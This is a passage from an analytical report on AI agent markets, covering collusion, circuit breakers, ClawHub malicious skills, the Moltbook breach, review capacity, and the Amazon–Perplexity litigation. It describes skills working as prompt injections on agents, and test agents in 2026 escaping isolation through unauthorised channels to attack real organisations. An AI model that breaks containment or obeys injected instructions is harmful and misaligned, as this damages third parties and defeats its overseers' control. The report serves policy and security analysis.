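The best real-market evidence comes from German petrol stations that used pricing software without language models. Profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted the software, but not when only one did. Reid and colleagues estimate that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations, an increase that drivers paid for whether or not they knew about pricing software.

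This kind of harm is more likely than a sudden crisis, and not all the remedies favor the same kind of market. A greater variety of sellers can weaken collusion, which is a reason to keep entry open, but detecting collusion requires someone who can see prices across the market. The market's operator may have its own reasons not to look for it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, at the customers' expense.

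### What trading halts have done

The five-second pause in 2010 is an encouraging example for circuit breakers in agent markets, although nobody can know what would have happened without it. American regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for stopping the whole market. On four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall stopped all share trading for 15 minutes. Trading resumed without a repeat of the 2010 crash, but prices kept falling until later that month.

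Trading halts can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares those funds owned had stopped trading.

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model how this could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. In January 2016, new rules in China stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January, the market reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the 15-minute halt. Trading on 7 January lasted less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rules that evening. Prices might have fallen that far anyway, but the speed of the selling fits the theory.

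Agents could worsen the rush to leave a market before trading halts. If they can read the rules for a halt, they can calculate how close the market is to one, and agents with similar models might all decide to leave at the same moment. The secret triggers that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make that calculation harder.

How a pause is triggered also matters. Wang and Saxena simulated the pause that American exchanges apply to large shares, which compares the current price with the average over the previous five minutes. The pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

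Another rule worked much better: software outside the model froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. This reduced the average deepest fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused false alarms, halting 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times in a typical calm hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. The simulated agents could not anticipate a halt, so the test does not show whether real agents would rush to sell before one. A broker could apply this rule to its customers' agents without controlling the market in which they trade.

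### What would show that contagion is likely

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the AI models are than on how varied, connected and well supervised the agents are. His model is untested, but researchers could measure several of the effects it describes.

The simplest test would be to measure how buyers respond to a small price change. The switching cycle becomes a serious possibility if most agents leave a seller within an hour and assistants from rival companies leave together, but it is remote if customers leave gradually over several weeks. Outages offer another test. Li and Bandyopadhyay mention a study of share trading around ChatGPT outages, and researchers could study hotel bookings or energy contracts in the same way. A large change in prices or sales whenever one company's agents went offline would show that the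 market depended heavily on them.

Regulators would also need to know how much money agents can move out of bank and brokerage accounts without a person's approval, and how much of their trading uses borrowed money. If both amounts were low, shopping agents would be very unlikely to start a crisis. Sellers' debts matter too. If many small hotels had borrowed heavily and relied on one assistant for most of their bookings, a sudden switch by the assistant to other hotels could leave them unable to repay their banks. The losses would then reach people who had never booked a room through an agent.

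## How secure open networks and contained environments have proved

Agents can affect each other through shared software as well as through prices. Many use add-ons from the same public collections, so one dangerous add-on can harm agents that never trade with each other. The best-documented case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Users extend it with "skills", packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular job. They can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

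Early in 2026 almost anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub, though it was not a fully open market because its operators could remove skills. A publisher needed only a week-old account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*.

### ClawHavoc

The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. It traced 335 to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills claimed to offer functions such as summarising videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets, but told the user to install another program first. On Apple computers, that program stole passwords, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals can rent this malware for $500 to $1,000 a month.

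By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. Other counts differ widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a separate analysis that attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76 that researchers confirmed by hand, but they did not have time to check every skill their software had flagged. Criminals republish the same skill under new names, which inflates any count that includes copies. None of these figures measures how many people lost money.

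### How one skill reaches strangers

Suppose a thief publishes a skill for comparing hotel prices, and Anna and Ben both install it. When either asks for a room, the assistant loads the skill's instructions into the text its model reads. This works much like a prompt injection, except that the user installed the skill deliberately. The assistant then follows the instructions using its own access to files, passwords and accounts. The thief has to upload the skill only once to reach both Anna and Ben, who don't have to deal with each other or with the thief.

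*MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, explains that an attacker can also disguise theft as part of a skill's job, for example by presenting the collection of passwords as setting up a login. In one case, using a skill once made the agent run the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

Some skills exploit an agent's role in the market without installing malware. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes one that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and every agent with the skill would then recommend different products.

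Another skill turned agents whose owners didn't know each other into a coordinated group of buyers by making them pool their cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could buy a new digital token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, then sell at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

ClawHub responded to the February reports by scanning new skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, and with its own automated reviewer, ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked, including the two just described. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. It could not shut down a server outside the marketplace that had distributed malware in the first wave, and the server was still active more than three months after its discovery.

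### Moltbook's missing people

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million members. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people had registered them, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and that a person could post while pretending to be an agent.

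The number of people may be even lower than 17,000. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) counted 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X, but 31% of them had no followers and may have existed only to own agents. Many of the agents may have been inactive. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified 175,036 agents in 61 days of Moltbook data, about an eighth of the number claimed.

Moltbook was not a market, but the same weakness would make a Sybil attack easy in one. A seller with 88 agents could use them to give himself 88 good reviews without selling anything.

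Wiz also discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. It contained private messages, 35,000 email addresses and the secret keys that agents used to prove their identity. Some messages included keys to OpenAI accounts belonging to the agents' owners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that an attacker with an agent's key could post as that agent. An attacker could also have edited a popular post to plant a prompt injection for thousands of agents to read. Wiz changed a post to show that such edits were possible. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around the site's checks on who was an agent and ran prompt-injection campaigns there.

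Moltbook closed the last of the security holes just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. It also went offline temporarily and replaced every agent's key, according to VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*. Koi, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to publicise them, but ClawHub and Moltbook both acted on the findings.

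### The leakage problem

These cases suggest putting a boundary around agents, but a market must be able to affect the outside world to be useful. Each link that allows this could also let out a dangerous agent or the effects of a mistake, a conflict that Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem.

The risk grows with the number of links. If a market has *n* links and each has an independent chance *p* of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is

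1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each link independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 5% with five links and about 39% with 50. To bring the risk back to 5% with 50 links, the operator would have to cut each link's chance of failure to about 0.1%. A market that adds links as it grows therefore has to keep improving its security to stay as safe as it was when it was small.

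Closing the riskiest links would improve security, but customers may value those links most. Tomašev and colleagues recommend building prototypes for narrow uses first, to learn which kinds of link an operator can control. For instance, an operator might begin with agents that only compare prices, and later allow them to make payments.

### Escapes from tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

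The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it three days later, before OpenAI knew that the boundary of its test had failed. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some from as far back as April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software published by one model had run on 15 systems. Neither company had meant to let its agents attack anyone outside.

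These incidents are only indirect evidence about markets. The agents in the tests were looking for weaknesses in computer systems, while Ben's assistant is looking for a hotel room, so it should have less reason to test the boundary. But a market would have many more links to the outside world than a well-designed test, and the money inside would attract human attackers. Nobody has published a count of similar tests in which the boundary held, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents.

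*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes scoring such evidence on each point that a claim depends on, and treating the claim as no stronger than its weakest necessary point. A trial market with realistic agents, excellent records and imaginary payments might show how the agents bargain, but it would provide almost no evidence that the payment gate would stop a theft. By the same rule, a leak from a cybersecurity test shows that isolation can fail in practice, but not how often it would fail in a market.

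### How much people can check

Human approval could catch some harmful transactions before they leave a market. If a market handled a million transactions a day and each review took two minutes, the reviews would take about 33,300 hours a day. That would require about 4,170 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break, each making 240 decisions a day.

If a reviewer is paid $25 an hour, a two-minute check costs about 83 cents. That is cheap protection for a $300 hotel deposit, but it would end the trade in data lookups that cost a few cents. Reviewing every transaction is therefore realistic only in a market with few, large deals.

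A 1% sample would need only about 42 reviewers. But if the thief takes $300 at a time, he will complete 99 thefts on average, worth $29,700, before the reviewers see one, even if they recognise every theft they see. A sample is more useful for detecting a large campaign. If a criminal carried out 335 thefts, the reviewers would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. They could then close his account, but most of his victims would already have paid.

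The operator could instead use software to choose which transactions people review, such as large payments to new sellers. This makes much better use of 42 reviewers. However, the transactions it doesn't select go unchecked, and a thief can learn to avoid review by keeping his requests small and ordinary.

Asking each customer to approve his own purchases avoids the staffing problem, because the number of people checking grows with the number of customers. Ben also knows better than a stranger whether he wants the room. But he might approve the thief's listing if it looks genuine, and constant approval requests would use up the time the assistant was meant to save.

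Approval also protects the user only if the screen shows what will happen. Li and colleagues describe four flaws in OpenClaw's approval system, each caused by a mismatch between what the system showed the user and what it then ran. For example, an attacker could change what a command did after the user had chosen to always allow it. Closer attention from users would not have helped, because the information they relied on was wrong.

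### App stores and open software registries

App stores need fewer reviewers because they check products instead of transactions. Apple (2025) reported in *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions over the last five years* that it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected more than 1.9 million, about a quarter. Many of these had ordinary faults, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that an app was dangerous. Apple reviewed about 21,000 submissions a day, far fewer than the million transactions in the example.

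Open software registries such as npm and PyPI let anyone publish code packages without prior approval, so criminals can distribute malicious code as quickly as programmers can share useful tools. In its *2024 State of the Software Supply Chain*, Sonatype, which sells protection against malicious packages, counted more than 512,000 of them in a single year. Programmers still depend on these registries because writing everything themselves would be far more expensive.

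Android allows a more direct comparison, because its users can install apps from Google's store or from elsewhere. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (2025), Google said it had found over 50 times more malware from internet sources than in its store. This suggests that review works, but Google profits from its store, and the figure does not account for how many apps people install from each source. Some criminals may also have moved elsewhere because the store rejected them, in which case review protected the store's customers partly by diverting criminals to other people.

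Another weakness of review at entry is that a product can change afterwards. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found weak vetting and developers who changed how an add-on worked after Amazon had approved it. The publisher of ClawHub's financial adviser could also change its recommendations after review, because they came from a website the publisher controlled.

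Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, also give figures on the drawbacks of stricter review. They examined 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026. The registry's automated reviewer had classified 206 as malicious, 25,504 as suspicious and 41,743 as clean. Three scanners had checked most of them: VirusTotal; a static analysis program, which looks for risky patterns in code and text; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for skills that give an agent too much power or fail to explain what they do. The table shows what would happen if ClawHub refused every skill that a scanner flagged.

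| Refuse a skill if flagged by | Malicious skills refused, out of 206 | Clean skills refused, out of 41,743 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 150 | 1,847 |
| Static analysis | 26 | 1,355 |
| SkillSpector | 14 | 13,633 |
| Any of the three | 156 | 15,273 |

The table shows that using all three scanners instead of VirusTotal alone would block only six more malicious skills but more than 13,000 additional clean ones. SkillSpector's warnings are not meant to block skills automatically. A legitimate skill that reads a user's email may deserve a warning because it needs extensive access, but a marketplace that refused it would lose a useful product.

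The table probably makes VirusTotal look more accurate than it is, because the automated reviewer used the scanners' results when classifying each skill. Most of the classifications have not been confirmed by a human. The share of malicious skills was 12% in Koi's audit and 0.3% here, but the two counts used different methods, so the difference does not show a decline. The figures are still good evidence that no single scanner should decide which skills to admit, because 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three scanners.

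### What a boundary prevents, delays and concentrates

Containment works best against harms that depend on a connection the operator doesn't need. Microsoft's researchers could safely let prompt injections divert every payment in their simulation because the money was imaginary. In a real market, a payment gate could have stopped agents from pooling their cryptocurrency in a stranger's wallet, unless their owners had approved such transfers. Checking who owned each agent could also have prevented 17,000 people from appearing to be 1.5 million.

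A boundary mostly gives the operator more time to respond to a poisoned tool. Some harmful skills will pass any review, and others will become harmful afterwards. The operator can then remove the skill and freeze payments, which nobody can do across the whole open web. A boundary also gives the operator more time to stop an agent that is trying to escape, but this helps only if the operator is watching. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

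Containment can also make an operator's mistakes more serious. Moltbook's free registration allowed the fake crowd, but a fault in one central database exposed the keys and put 1.5 million agents at risk at once. A controlled market could make the same mistake, and the results would be worse if it also stored its traders' legal identities and deposits.

Dividing the traders among several markets would limit the damage from any one mistake. Suppose a single market has a million customers and a 1% chance each year of exposing all their records. It would expose an average of 10,000 people a year, and so would ten markets with 100,000 customers each and the same chance of a breach. The chance of at least one breach would rise to nearly 10%, but a breach would usually affect 100,000 people instead of a million. A single large operator might still be safer if it could afford much better security.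 The ten markets would lose their advantage if they all ran on the same software, because an attacker who found one flaw could use it against all of them.

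## Who decides which agents may trade

Companies have begun to decide which agents may trade, mostly without waiting for regulators. A shop may refuse an outside agent to protect its customers, its profits, or both. The dispute that has gone furthest in court began when Amazon tried to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent.

### How Amazon and Perplexity fell out

In 2024 Perplexity gave paying subscribers a feature called Buy with Pro, which placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon first complained on 19 November, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. One of its objections was that customers might struggle to return goods bought through somebody else's account. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, that Perplexity then agreed to stop and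 to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

Perplexity then released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log into a customer's own Amazon account and buy things. In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Comet was presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

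A browser normally sends each website a short label, called a user-agent string, that names the software. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. Perplexity's reluctance is understandable, but without the label Amazon can't tell a customer from a program acting for one, which makes fraud harder to investigate.

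Kaba also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. He cited reports that attackers could manipulate Comet with prompt injections. His more commercial complaints were that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and that it did not offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way.

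Perplexity called Amazon's demand "bullying" in a blog post quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). It said Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its pages, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. On appeal, Perplexity also said that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools, as Atkins reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026).

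### From the injunction to the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000.

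On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction blocking Perplexity from accessing Amazon until the case is decided. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* describes her reasoning that an outside company may break the law if it keeps using a site after the owner has withdrawn permission, even if the site's users consent. She also counted the time Amazon's staff spent investigating as a loss.

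She barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction*. About a week later, two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

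Groups outside retail also took positions on the appeal. MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban* reports that the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that a win for Amazon would make research harder for journalists. Digital Content Next, which represents news companies, told the court that such a ruling would help journalism.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the judges traced a purchase through the software. Suppose Ben asks Comet to find a kettle. The browser on his computer fetches the page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers. Those servers never contact Amazon's, but send back an instruction, such as "click this button", which the assistant carries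 out in Ben's browser.

The judges then considered whether Perplexity was using the assistant to gain access itself. They decided that the user gained access, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to people and companies, and the judges regarded even an advanced assistant as a tool. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so they resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. They worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

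Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision does not establish a right to send an agent. McCarthy, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open claims based on contracts or other harm, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. So even if Amazon cannot use the anti-hacking law against Perplexity, it might still be able to close Ben's account. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks in his comments where the ruling leaves users legally.

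The result also depends on which computer contacts the shop. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that AI companies avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. An agent running in a company's data centre could therefore have less legal protection than the same agent running on Ben's laptop. But where the software runs is a poor guide to whether it can resist a prompt injection or will spend his money sensibly.

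Amazon has since attacked the factual basis of the decision. Its amended complaint alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, as Eslinger reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). By 1 December the judge had cut parts of the amended case but let Amazon pursue its still unproven claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

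### The block on Muse

Meta released its Muse agent on 8 September 2026, two days before the full court rejected Amazon's request. Muse can shop, fill in forms and send emails, and within a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its site and, when that failed, blocked it on 20 September (Bishop, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026).

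Customers who tried to use Muse saw a warning, reproduced in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that they had agreed to those conditions. Amazon was now relying on its contract with the customer, an approach the Ninth Circuit's footnote had left open.

Amazon's complaints were similar to those it had made about Comet. Its terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, and Muse did not, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon also objected that Muse could read account pages and purchase histories.

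Meta said at the launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them and could not see payment methods. The agent pays with a card number generated for a single purchase. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, it asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything it sends online.

These safeguards address only some of Amazon's objections. If they work, a thief who hijacks Muse will find it hard to steal Ben's card number. But when Ben asks Meta's agent to reorder something, it can still read what he bought last year. Ben may be happy with that, and the purchases are his own, but Meta also sells advertising and could use the information for that.

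Meta may also be less able than Perplexity to rely on the August ruling. Muse runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. If that machine is on Meta's servers, Meta's computers contact Amazon directly, unlike Perplexity's. Digital Trends reports that Amazon was still in discussions with Meta and would not say whether it might sue.

### Safety, revenue or both

Amazon also runs shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. This fits Amazon's demand that agents be open about what they are and respect a shop's refusal. But Amazon also complained that Meta had not asked permission before sending Muse, while brands that don't want to be included in Buy for Me have to ask to be left out.

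Amazon's reported plan for a "World Product Graph" raises a similar tension. According to etailment's *Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (2026), which summarises a report based on an internal draft, Amazon would build this database partly by collecting product data from other retailers' websites, and use it to keep customers in its own shop for longer. It is uncertain whether the plan will go ahead. Amazon could defend treating the two practices differently, because reading public product pages is less intrusive than logging into a customer's account. Still, the plan would give Amazon's assistant information from rival shops while those shops' assistants could not shop at Amazon.

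A simple invented example shows why the block itself reveals little about the motive. Suppose a shop makes $3 on a typical sale and another $2 from the advertisements a person sees along the way. An agent ignores the advertisements, so the shop makes only $3 if it sells to one. If it blocks the agent, some customers will come back and shop for themselves, and the rest will go elsewhere. With no other costs, blocking pays if the share who come back, *p*, satisfies

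5*p* > 3,

which means that more than 60% have to return. Now suppose that fraud and complaints cost the shop an average of $1 for every sale to an agent. It then makes $2 on such a sale, so blocking pays if more than 40% return.

| | No extra cost from agents | $1 extra cost per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Shop without advertising | Blocking never pays | More than 67% must return |
| Shop that makes $2 from advertising | More than 60% must return | More than 40% must return |

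If nearly all of a shop's customers return, it would block the agent for either reason alone. Amazon has many loyal customers and a large advertising business, so it would have a commercial reason to exclude even a perfectly safe agent, unless it could charge the agent's maker or advertise to agents.

How a shop treats safe agents is better evidence of its motives. A shop concerned only with security would presumably publish what an agent must prove and admit any agent that proves it. Kaba asked Perplexity to identify its agent and to respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its shop. He said that Amazon welcomed discussions with AI companies, but an agent could meet every security demand in his letter and still be refused. Safety is a good reason to demand identification, but an unlimited veto goes well beyond what safety requires, so Amazon probably has both motives.

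### How other companies set their terms

OpenAI began with a more open plan. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and said more than a million Shopify shops would follow. It also published the Agentic Commerce Protocol so other companies could build on the same method. In 2026 it limited checkout to selected partners and let merchants use their own payment pages. With ChatGPT Wallet, its newer payment tool, the buyer makes the final check.

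The retreat seems to have had more to do with practical difficulties than with safety. A shop has to keep prices and stock up to date inside someone else's app, calculate tax and delivery, and deal with returns. A large retailer can assign engineers to that work, while a shop with two employees needs a company such as Shopify to do it.

Google announced its Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026, after developing it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. It gives agents and shops a common way to handle a purchase, from product search to support after the sale. The retailer remains the legal seller and keeps its relationship with the customer, which addresses one objection shops have to outside agents. Anyone can use the published protocol, but Google still decides which retailers can sell through its search pages and the Gemini app.

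Walmart plans to admit outside agents through its own gateway and let customers cap what an agent may spend without asking. Like Amazon, it sells advertising, and it faces the same thieves. Spending caps and rules for agents deal with much of the security problem without excluding every outside agent. Walmart may be more willing to try this approach because it sells far less online than Amazon and so has more to gain. An assistant that compares the two stores may bring it customers who would otherwise have gone to Amazon out of habit.

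That advantage could disappear if Walmart became the shop most agents used. It would then have more loyal customers to lose and less to gain from being open. Its announced plans don't commit it to keep admitting agents on the same terms.

### How much trade is at stake

Estimates of agent commerce vary widely because they count different things. eMarketer, a market research company, forecast in late 2025 that AI platforms would account for about $21 billion of American online retail sales in 2026, or 1.5% of the total, which implies a total of about $1.4 trillion. Digiday's account of the forecast switches from billions to trillions, probably by mistake.

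The software company Salesforce produced a much larger figure by counting sales that AI influenced. It attributed $262 billion of worldwide online sales in the 2025 holiday season to AI and agents, about a fifth of the total. That includes sales that followed a recommendation from a shop's own software, which online shops used long before agents existed. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in October 2025 that agents could "orchestrate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion of sales worldwide by 2030. That figure is for sales agents might handle in the future, so it cannot be compared with money they already spend.

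None of these figures separates out the purchases that an agent completed by itself, which are probably few. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* says that people mainly use agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy, and it predicts that the block on Muse will have little effect on Amazon's total sales. Amazon and Meta are therefore fighting mostly over future customers, and the rules they settle on now may be hard to change once those customers arrive.

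Advocates of open markets expect small sellers to benefit, because an assistant can consider a shop its user has never heard of. Early traffic figures suggest that large marketplaces have benefited most. Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites, reported that about a fifth of clicks to Walmart from other sites in August 2025 came from ChatGPT. The share was similar for Etsy and under 3% for Amazon, which had been blocking AI companies' software.

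These are shares of clicks from other websites, which made up less than 5% of visits to the retailers, so a fifth of those clicks is about 1% of all visits. The figures describe visits by people, who may behave differently from agents. Etsy hosts many small sellers, so a click to Etsy may lead to a sale for one of them.

That seller has gained a customer but still depends on Etsy, which charges her fees and decides how to connect its catalogue to assistants and on what terms. If she sold the same bowl from her own website, an assistant might not find it, or might not trust a shop with twelve reviews. Agents may also spread their purchases less widely than people do. In the simulated market for repairs and treatments described earlier, sales were concentrated among fewer sellers than in the experiment with people.

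The evidence so far suggests that agents help small sellers who are already on large platforms, but it does not yet show that agents let these sellers do without the platforms. A better test would follow thousands of small shops before and after they began allowing agents, and measure profits after fees instead of visits.

### Why no company can set permeability alone

When Amazon blocks Muse from its shop, Muse can still spend the same customer's money at another, so the agent market remains just as closely connected to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues call this connection permeability. Because it depends on many actors' decisions, they describe changing it as a collective action problem, in which all would gain if everyone made the effort but each does best by leaving it to others.

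In a 1973 article, the economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey helmets as an example. Many players went without one because their opponents did, although a head injury could end a career. The only player wearing a helmet might see a little less well or look timid, but if every player wore one, nobody would be at a disadvantage. A player could therefore sensibly go without a helmet and still vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. North America's National Hockey League introduced such a rule for new players in 1979.

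Agent companies could be in a similar position. Imagine ten equally large companies that provide shopping assistants. Each could delay large payments for an hour so that people have time to notice a fraud or a sudden surge in orders. The delay costs a company $1 million a year and prevents $2 million of harm, spread evenly across all ten companies' customers. Suppose each company cares about its own customers' losses as much as its own. If *k* companies adopt the delay, each of them gains, in millions of dollars,

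0.2*k* − 1.

A company that acts alone loses $800,000. If all ten act, each gains $1 million. Six are enough for those who act to come out ahead, by $200,000 each. But the other four then gain $1.2 million each without paying anything, so each of the six has a reason to drop out.

The problem may be harder in practice. Customers who dislike waiting an hour could switch to a company without the delay, which would make it more expensive to adopt the delay first. Companies also care less about losses that fall on people who use no assistant, such as a hotel's employees. But a company embarrassed by a fraud might adopt the delay on its own to win back trust.

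Amazon's example shows that a company acting alone can sometimes profit from restricting agents, but Amazon restricted other companies' agents in its own shop. A company that makes its own assistant slower than its rivals' has no such advantage. Companies therefore have most reason to draw boundaries that keep competitors out, and these do little to stop a failure from spreading.

Card networks could solve part of the problem. Visa and Mastercard already set rules that bind the banks and shops that use their cards, so either could require a delay or a spending limit for every purchase by an agent. No shop that takes the card could then gain by ignoring the delay or limit. But the networks earn more when people spend more, which gives them a reason not to impose such rules. An agent that paid in digital currency would also avoid them.

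The companies could also make an agreement among themselves, but this carries a legal risk because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Ten companies that agreed on an hour's delay might be able to defend it as a safety measure. If the leading shops agreed to turn away a new assistant, it would look more like an illegal boycott.

### What public authorities have done

Governments can bind everyone in their territory, and in banking they have already done so. European payment law requires the payer to confirm most electronic payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the confirmation must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. Some payments are exempt, including many up to €30. The rule predates shopping agents, but it limits what they can spend without a person's approval. No bank loses customers by obeying it,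 because its rivals have to obey it too.

The same body of law contains the nearest thing to conditional access now operating on a large scale. Since 2018, European banks have had to let licensed payment companies access a customer's account if the customer agrees. The company must identify itself, and the bank may refuse only for good reasons, such as evidence of fraud. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest banks to build common connections for this purpose, and by mid-2025 more than 15 million people and businesses were using them.

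Ben can therefore authorise a licensed company to pay from his bank account, and his bank cannot refuse the company merely because it competes with the bank's own app. He has no equivalent right for his account with a shop. The delegation right discussed earlier would extend the idea to shops. That is harder because banks were already licensed and supervised. For shops, someone would have to decide which ones the right covered and who would license the agents.

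The American attempt to create a similar right in banking has stalled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule in October 2024, and banks immediately challenged it. In 2025 the bureau began to reconsider whom consumers may appoint to act for them and whether banks may charge for access, which are much the same questions that Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over. A court then suspended enforcement of the rule.

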